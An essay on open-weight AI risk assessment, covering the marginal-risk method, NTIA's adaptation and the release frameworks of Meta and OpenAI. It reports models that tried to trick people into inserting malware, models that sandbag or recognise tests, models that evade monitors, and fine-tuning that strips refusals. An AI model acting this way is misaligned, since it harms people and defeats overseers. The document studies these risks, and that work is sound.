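# Marginal Risk and Open-Weight AI: Can a Method Built for Misuse Assess Accidents, Misalignment and Structural Harm?

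## Open weights and the kinds of risk they raise

An open-weight model is an artificial-intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service that its developer runs or authorises. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about when a developer should publish a capable model's parameters, because publication spreads a useful technology widely but is irreversible. Much of the debate now concerns marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds beyond a stated baseline, such as existing technology, a closed release of the same model, or the open models already in circulation. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science with contributors from 30 countries, records a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right measure for greater openness. *On the Societal Impact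 of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known academic method for estimating marginal risk, a method built for deliberate misuse. It is much less clear whether it can assess accidents, models with unwanted tendencies of their own, or shifts in the balance of power.

### Weights, access and agents

The parameters are mostly weights. A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units joined by connections, and a weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. During training, the developer runs a huge number of examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong, so the final weights hold what the model has learned. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions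 of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access to AI models. Google kept Flamingo entirely in-house, while Midjourney lets people use its image generator only through an application. Programmers can connect their own software to Anthropic's Claude 4, and OpenAI lets customers adapt GPT-5 without giving them its weights. These models are all closed. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight because their weights can be downloaded. People often call such models "open source", but the term is usually inaccurate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, and none supplies the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The missing data hardly matters for most questions of risk. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out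 in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights are what a person needs to repurpose a model, and that licence terms forbidding particular uses are hard to enforce once the weights are released.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the behaviour of a finished model. People use it to adapt a model to medical note-taking, for example, or to a language with few speakers. Developers also use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and later fine-tuning can undo that training. A modified version of a released model is called a derivative. People often publish their derivatives, so others may run a model that the original developer has never seen.

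Self-hosting means running a model on hardware one controls, so the developer neither sees nor limits its use. Many image generators run on an ordinary laptop. Serving or fine-tuning the largest language models, however, takes substantial computing power and expertise, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

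An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's email account, and left to carry out tasks over many steps. Bengio and colleagues say an agent's failures can do more harm than a chatbot's because a person has to act on a chatbot's bad advice before anything happens, while an agent may already have deleted the file or sent the message.

As of December 2026, the leading open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its weights became public on November 4. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists it at 337 points on the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models from different years. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on December 1 and scores 323. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368, and both open models trail the closed frontier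 by months. Which of the two open models scores higher depends on the test. In a comparison that Amazon (2026) published with the release, Kimi leads 77.9 to 74.2 on the public coding benchmark DeepSWE, while Ergo leads 65.4 to 58.6 on a private set of software tasks from Amazon's own businesses. Z.AI's GLM 5.3 and the French company Mistral's Large 4 score lower on both. These models can do real work as agents. For example, Ergo wrote a complete chess program with a computer opponent from one 31-word prompt, with no further help.

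### What changes when the weights are public

Kapoor and colleagues identify five properties that separate open models from closed ones: broader access, greater customisability, local use, irreversible release and weak monitoring.

Open-weight models broaden access by definition, because their weights must be widely available. A developer can try to restrict who gets the weights, as Meta did with LLaMA 1 in March 2023, but such limits are hard to enforce, and the public may get the model anyway. People still need skill and computing power to use it.

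Users can customise an open-weight model more than a closed developer would permit. They can fine-tune it, prune it (remove parts of the network), quantise it (store the weights less precisely, so that the model runs on cheaper machines) or train away its refusals. The difference is one of degree, because some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, within tighter limits, and researchers have used it to strip out safeguards.

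A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model locally, without sending anyone's records to the developer. Local copies also make the release irreversible. The developer can stop offering the files and ask hosting sites to take them down, but existing copies keep working, and their owners can share them through peer-to-peer networks. Bengio and colleagues observe that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to all users at once, whereas the developer of an open model has no guarantee that users will adopt an update.

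How weak the monitoring is depends on where the model runs. The developer sees nothing when it runs on a user's own machine, or, by default, on a general cloud service. But companies that specialise in hosting models know which ones they are running, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them.

The five properties describe who can change, monitor and stop a model, regardless of what its users intend, so a developer who cannot see an attack cannot see an honest mistake either. Kapoor and colleagues derive benefits from the same properties, including faster innovation, easier scientific access and less dependence on a few suppliers. One benefit bears directly on accidents, because they expect customisation to make downstream systems more varied, so that fewer fail in the same way at the same time. Tse and colleagues worry instead that when a few open base models underlie a large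 share of applications, an unnoticed flaw spreads to all of them. Both effects are plausible, and which one dominates probably depends on how deep the flaw lies, since light fine-tuning can change a model's style and subject matter without removing an existing vulnerability.

### Misuse, accidents and structure

The usual vocabulary for these harms owes much to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). At the time, most writers sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses a model to cause, such as a phishing campaign. An accident is harm that neither the developer nor the operator of a system intended, such as a collision after a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that these two categories missed a great deal because they direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, the person who abused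 the technology or the machine that failed. They added a third category, structural risk, which is harm that arises from how a technology changes incentives and the balance of power, without any one actor's malice or error causing it. Some documents call this "systemic risk", though the European Union's AI Act gives that phrase a different meaning.

Their illustration is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables made mobilisation fast and all-or-nothing. On one prominent account, which historians still dispute, this helped push states that were acting mostly in self-defence into a much larger war. If that account is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them. Nuclear deterrence may be a modern counterpart. If AI helps states find one another's missiles and submarines, a state that fears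 losing its ability to retaliate would have reason to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish misuse, accidents and structural harm by asking what change would have prevented the harm. For misuse, it is a change in a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, and for an accident, a change in an engineer's patience, competence or caution. In a structural case, changing any single actor's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

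The categories overlap, as their own example shows. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse, and adds that some harms can occur without malice or incompetence. Those harms are the reason to have a separate category.

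Misalignment and loss of control span these categories. Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue ends or use means that its developer and operator do not want. It is a property of the model, and it may do no harm until somebody gives the model a task. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. Developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback made models better at convincing human judges that their answers were correct, but the answers were no more accurate. A model may also learn the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

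Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They say it requires a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that agents could not yet work on their own for long enough to cause loss of control. That judgement already looks out of date. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, engaged in sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. Among other things, the models tried to trick people into putting malware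 into an open-source software project. Any harm from such an episode would be an accident, and the behaviour is evidence of misalignment. It is not loss of control as long as the testers can shut the models down.

### Four cases at the boundaries

Suppose that a small firm downloads a model, runs it as an agent on its own server and tells it to free up disk space, and the agent deletes the backups. This is an accident, because nobody wanted it to happen, and a more careful instruction would have prevented it. It is harder to say how careless a person can be before the harm no longer counts as an accident. A comment under Whittlestone's post borrows a scale from the law. It runs from intent through oblique intent (the harm is a known side effect), recklessness (the person knows there is a chance of harm) and negligence (the person should have known) to accident in the strict sense, which the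 person could not have foreseen. Misuse requires that somebody intend the harm, so recklessness and negligence fall on the accident side. Oblique intent is less clear, because an operator who runs an agent knowing that it will break into strangers' computers to complete a task looks very much like a misuser.

Calling the rest an accident does not mean that no one is to blame. Commenting on another online post, *why i hate the accident vs misuse ai x risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah remarks that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes count as accidents and that people blame Boeing for them. The disk-space case also borders on misalignment if the instruction was clear and the agent chose a method that any sensible reader of that instruction would have ruled out.

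Someone might deliberately release an agent with money, a rented server and an order to keep itself running whatever anyone does. If the person means harm, this is misuse in its origin, and if the order succeeds, it is also loss of control in its outcome. Bengio and colleagues list other motives besides malice. Some people believe that less human control over AI would be good, and others may grow attached to a system and want to lift its restrictions on ethical grounds. A person who frees an agent out of sympathy may expect no harm at all, so the result is closer to recklessness than to misuse, even though the release was deliberate. The developer of a closed model can cut off the account through which an agent runs, but if the model is downloaded and self-hosted, only whoever controls the hardware can cut the agent off.

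The harmless fine-tune is the best documented of the four. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on even benign data degrades a model's safety training. Tse and colleagues add that some commonly used datasets have this effect, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often fail to flag the change. In an accident of this kind, a clinic might fine-tune a model on its own notes, find that it writes better summaries, and never learn that it now refuses less often.

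If the clinic publishes its derivative and a stranger uses it for a fraud that the original model would have refused to assist, the stranger's act is misuse, but the clinic's accident made it easier. Some people do strip out safeguards on purpose, and they can do it cheaply. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of one large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. An analyst who looked only for such people, however, would overlook the clinic. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists both benign and hostile fine-tuning among the changes that have brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe as released. If the clinic's model goes beyond obeying bad requests and starts to do things that neither the clinic nor the stranger wants, then the fine-tuning has produced a misaligned model by accident.

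Finally, suppose that a government downloads an open model and uses it for military planning, in compliance with the model's licence and the government's own laws. The model works as it should and nobody has attacked anyone. Any harm would come from how rivals respond, so the case is structural. It also passes the avalanche test, because if this one government abstained, all the others could still use the weights. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence policymaker Bob Work on the same pressure in autonomous weapons. Work expected to pursue them only if adversaries did so first and gained an operational advantage from machine speed.

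However, whether a use is legal does not determine whether it is misuse. A government that legally uses the model to persecute its critics is misusing it, because it intends harm. Nor is a breach of licence necessarily misuse. Özcan and colleagues, for example, mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. If the allegations are true, the effect on the balance of power would have been the same had Meta given permission. It is also unclear whether such adoption is harmful. Kapoor and colleagues count a wider distribution of decision-making power among the benefits of open models, and a government that adopts one may simply become less dependent on a foreign supplier.

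Public discussion of open weights still focuses heavily on misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats managing open-weight models mainly as a misuse problem and covers loss of control under a separate heading. Misuse is also the easiest of these harms to analyse, because an analyst can describe the misuser's aims and resources in advance. Kapoor and colleagues' six-step method starts with that description. The careless firm and the clinic have no harmful aim to describe, and the government's aims may explain very little of the damage. Can a method made for misuse assess accidents, misalignment, loss of control and structural harm?

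## How the marginal-risk method works and what it assumes

Kapoor and colleagues' method begins with a person who wants to do harm because it is borrowed from threat modelling in computer security. Before a bank puts a payment system online, for example, its engineers write down who might attack it, what the attackers would be after, how they would get in and what already stands in their way. This keeps the bank from spending money on defences against attacks that nobody would attempt. But the bank is studying threats to its own system, whereas an open-weight model is a tool that an attacker may use against anyone, and the attacker may already have other tools that do the job. Kapoor and colleagues therefore add a comparison with what the attacker could do without the model.

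Biological weapons illustrate the need to assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds, whether large or small. Open language models can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the public internet. Researchers who agree on both facts can still reach opposite conclusions about the risk if they don't say what they are comparing the model with.

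### The six steps

An analyst applies the method to one kind of misuse at a time.

1. Threat identification. The analyst names the misuse, describes how someone would carry it out, and says who the likely actors are and what resources they have. A lone hacker and a state agency work differently.
2. Existing risk. How much of this harm already happens, or could happen, without open models?
3. Existing defences. These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as laws against distributing child sexual abuse material.
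4. Evidence of marginal risk. Given the existing risk and defences, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add something. They may add nothing, for instance if a model repeats what is on Wikipedia, or if mail filters stop a phishing email whether a person or a machine wrote it.
5. Ease of defence. Defenders will respond to a new risk, so the analyst estimates how well they can do so. AI may help them, for example by detecting disinformation.
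6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The analyst writes down what the conclusion depends on, such as how fast models improve, how cheap they become to run and how quickly attackers adapt.

The fourth step lets the analyst choose the baseline for judging an open release. The baseline can be the world as it is or a hypothetical alternative, such as offering the same model only through the developer's own service. An analyst who uses the service as the baseline also has to check how well its safeguards work, because users often get around them. Kapoor and colleagues include this option partly to stop people from assuming that a closed release is safe.

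### Two worked examples

Their first example is automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find security flaws in other software. The possible attackers range from individual hackers to state-sponsored teams. Defenders have to worry about every flaw because an attacker needs only one that is unfixed. Attackers had good tools long before language models. Fuzzers feed a program unexpected input until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing a system's defences, can also help people who want to break in. Defenders run such tools on their own code first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.

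Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated this work with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for it, but it was unclear whether those tools used open models. It was also unclear how much keeping a model closed would prevent misuse. When the researchers gave ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 some code with a recently disclosed flaw, both models spotted it. The developer of a closed model can monitor such requests, but a programmer who wants to fix the flaw may send the same request as a hacker who wants to exploit it. Defenders could also benefit from the technology. Language models had already extended the coverage of a popular fuzzing tool, and defenders have better access to the systems they protect. Kapoor and colleagues therefore judged the marginal risk to be low.

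That judgement, made in February 2024, depends heavily on the assumptions they listed under the sixth step: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Models have improved so much since then that the judgement is of little use for assessing Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo, but an analyst can still use the list of assumptions to see what to re-examine.

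The second example is non-consensual intimate imagery, in this case sexual images made by digitally altering pictures of a real person. Typically, individuals or online groups make them, targeting both acquaintances and public figures. This harm, too, is older than open models. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with simpler techniques. Defenders could do little about the software, which was already widespread, but social media platforms could remove the images, and the non-profit StopNCII coordinated takedowns between them.

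In this case Kapoor and colleagues found clear evidence that open models had made the problem worse. Users had fine-tuned them to produce images of particular people, and once someone shared a fine-tuned model, others could use it without Photoshop skills. Developers of closed models could block these requests, but users of open models easily removed the guardrails. Many of the models ran on a phone or a laptop, so stopping their spread was no longer realistic. Platforms could still act against derivatives made for this purpose, and legislators were proposing penalties, but encrypted and anonymous channels would make a law hard to enforce. Better safeguards on future models would not help much, because people could keep using the old ones. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable.

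Both examples involve the same properties of open models, including irreversible release and weak monitoring. The verdicts differ mainly because of how defenders can use the model and what attackers could already do. A company can use a flaw-finding model to fix its own software, but a victim of fake sexual images gains nothing from having the image generator. The image generator also gave unskilled people a new ability, while skilled attackers already had fuzzers to find software flaws.

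Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies, each on a different misuse, against the six steps. Only one, on child sexual abuse material, covered them all. It found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums it examined, traced most of the computer-generated material to the open Stable Diffusion models, and reviewed the legal and technical defences. A study of biological weapons did not examine how a malicious person might proceed without AI. A study of disinformation showed that language models made propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of distributing it, which is probably much larger.

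Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete analysis may still be correct, though it does not establish a marginal risk on its own. Their count of six incomplete studies out of seven is a little harsh, because they did not limit their selection to studies that compared open models with something else, and a study that never attempted the comparison was bound to do badly on the fourth step. Their better point is that researchers had been arguing past one another, with each study covering some of the steps and making different assumptions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in August 2026, still lists the added risk of open over closed models as unclear.

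### Scope and stated limits

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase societal risk "by intentional misuse" beyond closed models or earlier technologies. Later they ask more generally what additional risk society faces because of open models, but all seven risks they assess are kinds of misuse. In their third footnote, they note that some people have discussed open models in connection with existential risk, through "speculative AI takeover scenarios, which we do not consider here", but they do not explain the decision further.

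The paper does not give accidents a footnote of their own. It comes closest to discussing them when it says customisation should make shared failures rarer. Its example of a shared failure is Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that exposed an enormous number of computers because so many used processors from the same makers. The paper counts variety as a benefit of openness, but none of the six steps tests that benefit.

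Kapoor and colleagues name three limits of the method. It cannot settle whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the marginal risk against the marginal benefits or to count what society loses if the developer keeps the model closed. It covers only known risks and leaves out "unknown unknowns", of which nobody has any prior understanding. And it can show that several actors need to work together, but it cannot get them to do so. Reducing fake sexual imagery, for example, would require model developers to coordinate with social media companies and with sites such as CivitAI, where people share modified image models. Kapoor and colleagues expect that other approaches will have to fill these gaps. They do not list the restriction to misuse as a limit, presumably because they regarded it as the paper's subject and not as a defect of the method.

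### Which assumptions are essential

The method also makes assumptions that Kapoor and colleagues leave mostly unstated. They give their verdicts in words, but some notation helps to sort these assumptions. Let R₁ be the expected harm of some kind if a developer releases a model openly, and R₀ the expected harm of that kind at the baseline. The marginal risk is then R₁ − R₀. An assumption is essential if an analyst cannot do this subtraction without it.

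The marginal-risk method can assess harm that nobody intended. An analyst can compare the number of accidentally deleted databases with and without a release, just as they can compare the number of frauds. The *International AI Safety Report* defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release would increase or decrease "a given risk" relative to existing alternatives. This definition covers accidents and allows for releases that reduce risk. Tse and colleagues already list accident risks alongside misuse risks. They leave out loss of control and systemic risk because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes these worse than closed release does. That is itself a marginal-risk argument, but it is weak where researchers have not yet looked for the evidence.

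If intent is dropped, the first step needs something to replace the description of a malicious actor, which analysts used to decide what to look for. The replacement could be a description of the job an agent is doing, the permissions it has and the ways it could fail.

A second assumption is that one adequate tool serves an attacker as well as another. If a search engine already supplies a dangerous recipe, a model that also supplies it adds nothing, and the analyst can call the marginal risk low without estimating R₁ or R₀. This shortcut is useful when somebody has a fixed aim and is choosing a tool for it. It can fail even for misuse. Photoshop was adequate for a skilled person making fake sexual imagery, but open models still added a great deal of risk by letting unskilled people make it too. The analyst can do without the shortcut, but then has to estimate how often the harm would occur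 with and without the model, which is much harder. It is also unclear why the assumption should hold for accidents, since nobody chooses a tool to cause an accident.

Each marginal-risk comparison needs a fixed baseline, but analysts often add each new release to the baseline for the next. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence (2025)*, using existing models as a baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in the total risk from AI. The paper also calls it a "slippery slope" for a developer to justify an open release by comparing it with the developer's previous one. Even steady growth would be a problem, because an open model that enters the baseline stays there, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model from service.

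A fixed baseline solves this problem, and the original method has one. In the second and third steps, Kapoor and colleagues ask what risks and defences would exist without any open models. An assessor who follows that wording compares a world with open models to a world without them, however many have already been released. But a world without open models becomes harder to imagine every year, and the comparison is little help to a developer who wants to know what one more release would change.

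The same wording shows that the method can assess several releases together. Kapoor and colleagues hope it will guide assessments of new models, but an analyst could equally treat all of a year's releases as one event and estimate R₁ for that event. Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase overall. An analyst who looks only at single releases might approve each of these small increases.

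The hardest assumption to give up is that the analyst can name the harm and list the defences beforehand. Without a named harm, the analyst cannot estimate either side of the subtraction, and the authors concede this by excluding unknown unknowns. The difficulty already exists for misuse, since attackers also do things nobody expected. But an analyst who studies fraud knows that the fraudster wants money, and can guess where the next attempt will come. If a model has an unwanted tendency that no one has noticed, the analyst has no such clue and does not know which defences to list.

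### How the US government adapted the method

The American government took up marginal risk within months, in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had asked the department to report on the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. NTIA received 332 public comments, and the commenters generally agreed that it should consider marginal risks and benefits. Including the benefits partly addresses the first limit that Kapoor and colleagues state.

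NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions, each with its own baseline:

- Open models pose more of the risk than closed models do.
- Dual-use models pose more of it than other technology, such as search engines, and than AI models too small to fall under the order's definition.
- Future open models would add to the risk that already comes from weights in circulation.

NTIA considers the last condition most important when a government is thinking about restricting weights, since the government can hardly recall weights that people have already downloaded. This is a sensible way to judge what a restriction would achieve, but it is also a moving baseline of the kind just described. NTIA seems aware of the danger, because it warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

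Requiring all three conditions makes the test strict, and NTIA does not always apply it strictly. The order's definition starts at tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA mostly uses a cut-off of 10 billion. Yet the clearest harm it found, the large volume of fake sexual imagery, came from much smaller models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 860 million parameters. A literal reading of the second condition would put that model in the baseline and subtract its harm. NTIA instead counts the imagery as a marginal risk and acknowledges that it is extrapolating from models outside its remit. That was probably the right decision, but it shows how much the result can depend on what an analyst includes in the baseline.

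NTIA also goes beyond misuse in practice. In its chapter on societal risks, it quotes the definition that includes "intentional misuse", then discusses false statements that models produce by mistake and biased decisions in lending, health care and criminal sentencing. It also notes that a company can introduce security flaws into its own product by building on an open model. NTIA considers such flaws easier to prevent than attacks because the company does not want them. That is reasonable when the company knows what to look for, but much less so when nobody has found the flaw.

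Timing is a further difficulty, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. Their results help establish a baseline but provide little information about the next release. NTIA warns that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the weights have been released. In 2024 it found too little evidence either to support restrictions or to rule them out for the future, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. Officials would track leading indicators, set a threshold for each and prepare responses in advance. They would also treat the best closed models as an early warning of what open models could soon do.

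A template in the appendix shows how this might work for a person who wants to build a weapon. One indicator is how much training the person needs to succeed with a model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to none. Another is how hard it is to buy the materials. If someone with a master's degree could build the weapon with materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. The template is about misuse, but the general scheme is not limited to it. NTIA's examples of indicators include racial bias and the ability of AI agents to manipulate their surroundings.

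The executive order gave three examples of how a dual-use model could be dangerous: it could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception or obfuscation. Under public safety, NTIA assesses only the first two. In an endnote, it explains that the evasion of human control is an "as-yet speculative risk" that would probably require more capable systems with broader permissions, and that the report cannot yet discuss it meaningfully in greater depth.

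In the same endnote, NTIA begins a marginal-risk argument by noting that people can strip the safeguards from open models and run them with more permissions and in other settings than the developer intended. It did not pursue the argument because the agents of 2024 could not reliably handle complex or open-ended tasks on their own, and that reason no longer holds.

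## What open-weight developers' own release frameworks cover

A developer has to decide what to test for before it publishes a model's weights, because it cannot recall them if a later test goes badly. Many companies publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangers they will look for and which results would delay or stop a release. A framework alone is not evidence that a company ran the tests, but some companies also publish release reports describing the tests they ran on a particular model. In 2025, Meta's framework and OpenAI's study of its own open model both concentrated on misuse. By late 2026, several developers had also covered other risks, though not all the same ones.

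### Meta's misuse framework of 2025

Meta had been releasing the weights of its Llama models for nearly two years when it adopted version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. Meta (2025) listed the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, all of them in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons. They included a fully automated break-in at a well-protected corporate network and the spread of known chemical or biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. For each outcome, Meta described how an attacker might use a model to cause it, much as in the first of Kapoor and colleagues' six steps.

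An outcome had to meet four conditions to get on the list. It had to be catastrophic, and its effects had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta's experts had to be able to trace a path to it and simulate part of that path. It also had to be "net new", meaning nobody could already achieve it at the same scale or cost with existing tools.

The "net new" condition is a marginal-risk test, and Meta's top threshold contained another. Meta would stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" an attack and Meta could not reduce the risk. It defined "uniquely enable" to mean that the attack would not happen without that particular model. This threshold is very hard to meet, because if two available models could each enable the attack, neither would uniquely enable it. A lower threshold covered models that gave attackers significant help, and Meta would not release those until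 it had reduced the risk.

Meta's list included neither accidents nor loss of control. Meta mentioned deception by a model only as something that might make test results unreliable, and automated AI research only as something that might strengthen a model's other capabilities. It said that it assessed some other risks outside the framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that other companies' policies from 2024 already used thresholds for automated AI research and for autonomous replication, which means a model copying itself and keeping the copies running.

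### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. Other developers had estimated the dangers of their open models by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. But an attacker can download a model and train the refusals away, so the researchers trained away gpt-oss-120b's refusals themselves, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

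They assumed an attacker who could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused almost none of them and still did about as well on general tests. Next they trained it further for biology and for hacking. The biology training taught it to browse the web while working on an answer, and used data that included laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. The hacking training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

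The biology training raised the model's scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. On long written questions about creating biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused, while the retrained one beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The researchers compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level of danger. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

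The hacking training barely improved gpt-oss's performance. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model completed an attack on any of the five simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably attract attention.

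Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, ignored hints, or gave up and guessed. An attacker would struggle to get anything done with such a model, but a small firm that let it work on the firm's own server would risk accidents from the same failures. Wallace and colleagues did not test what damage those failures could do, since they were studying attackers.

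OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company considered before the release. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the High level in biology and chemistry or in hacking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that attackers could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of its own.

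The question about attackers comes closer to setting an absolute limit, although OpenAI defines High partly by how much a model adds to what a novice could already do. The question about other open models has a baseline that changes as those models do. Because of this, Wallace and colleagues warned that developers should also consider absolute risk.

If anything, the comparison overstated gpt-oss's risk relative to other open models, because the researchers did not give those models the same malicious training. They also acknowledged that test scores might miss other differences between models, such as how often each one makes things up, which would matter a great deal for accidents.

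OpenAI's policy tracks a third danger, AI that improves itself, but the study left it out. The researchers reasoned that gpt-oss was far from the High level and that a little extra training was unlikely to change that. That was a sensible reason to omit self-improvement for gpt-oss, which gave up and guessed, but it is a weaker one for Ergo, which can complete long software tasks on its own.

### Meta adds loss of control

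On April 7, 2026, Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers open and closed releases and adds loss of control to cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta uses "loss of control" much as Bengio and colleagues do, for cases in which people have no feasible way to recover control, and applies the term only to AI systems that could significantly affect the world.

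An analyst normally has to name a harm before assessing it, which is difficult when nobody knows what an uncontrolled system would do. Meta instead asks which means of control would have to fail first. It focuses on the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment and the ability to monitor the model in operation. Testers can check whether a model can defeat either one without having to predict what it would do afterwards.

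The tests have two stages. A model goes on to the harder stage if it has any of several basic abilities:

- It can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more.
- It can change its performance selectively on safety and capability tests, in an exercise designed to bring this out.
- It can carry out a side task that conflicts with its main task and still do the main task well.

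Two hours is a low threshold by December 2026 standards, so strong models should now routinely reach the harder stage. There, Meta's testers check whether the model can do the research work of a senior Meta engineer, recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, or get round a monitor undetected. If they cannot be reasonably confident that the model lacks the ability for evasion, they must treat it as having that ability.

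Meta also tests how a model tends to behave, since a model that can deceive people may rarely do so. Its two examples of acceptable scores are at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on the Agent Misalignment test. These limits look lenient, although such tests often put models under pressure they would seldom meet in ordinary work. Meta expects to revise the numbers.

Most accidents are still outside the framework because Meta has kept its four conditions for listing an outcome. An agent that deletes a firm's backups, for example, does not qualify because the result is not catastrophic. Many structural risks may also be excluded, because they build up gradually and the effects must be immediate or beyond remedy. Meta leaves such harms to its other safety processes. It describes people slowly becoming too dependent on AI to oversee it, and models copying themselves to other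 machines, but says these concerns need more research before it can set thresholds.

The new version sets a lower bar for counting a model as dangerous but calls for less drastic action when a model meets it. A model now reaches the high threshold if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to an attack or a failure of control, meaning it would be a material factor. "Stop development" has become "develop with mitigations", and "do not release" has become "deploy with mitigations". The change at the high threshold may be smaller than it sounds, because the 2025 version already called for Meta to reduce the risk of such models to a moderate level.

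Meta has also changed its baseline. It now counts an outcome as "net new" if nobody could achieve it with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. This definition avoids the moving-baseline problem, because open models already in circulation cannot raise the baseline. But Meta also describes experiments that measure how much a model helps people, and in these the control group may use existing AI models. As those models improve, a new model will seem to add less. Under the framework, Meta also compares each model with a "reference class" of similar models and publishes the results. It is unclear which comparison would decide a difficult case.

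### What Meta requires when it opens a closed model

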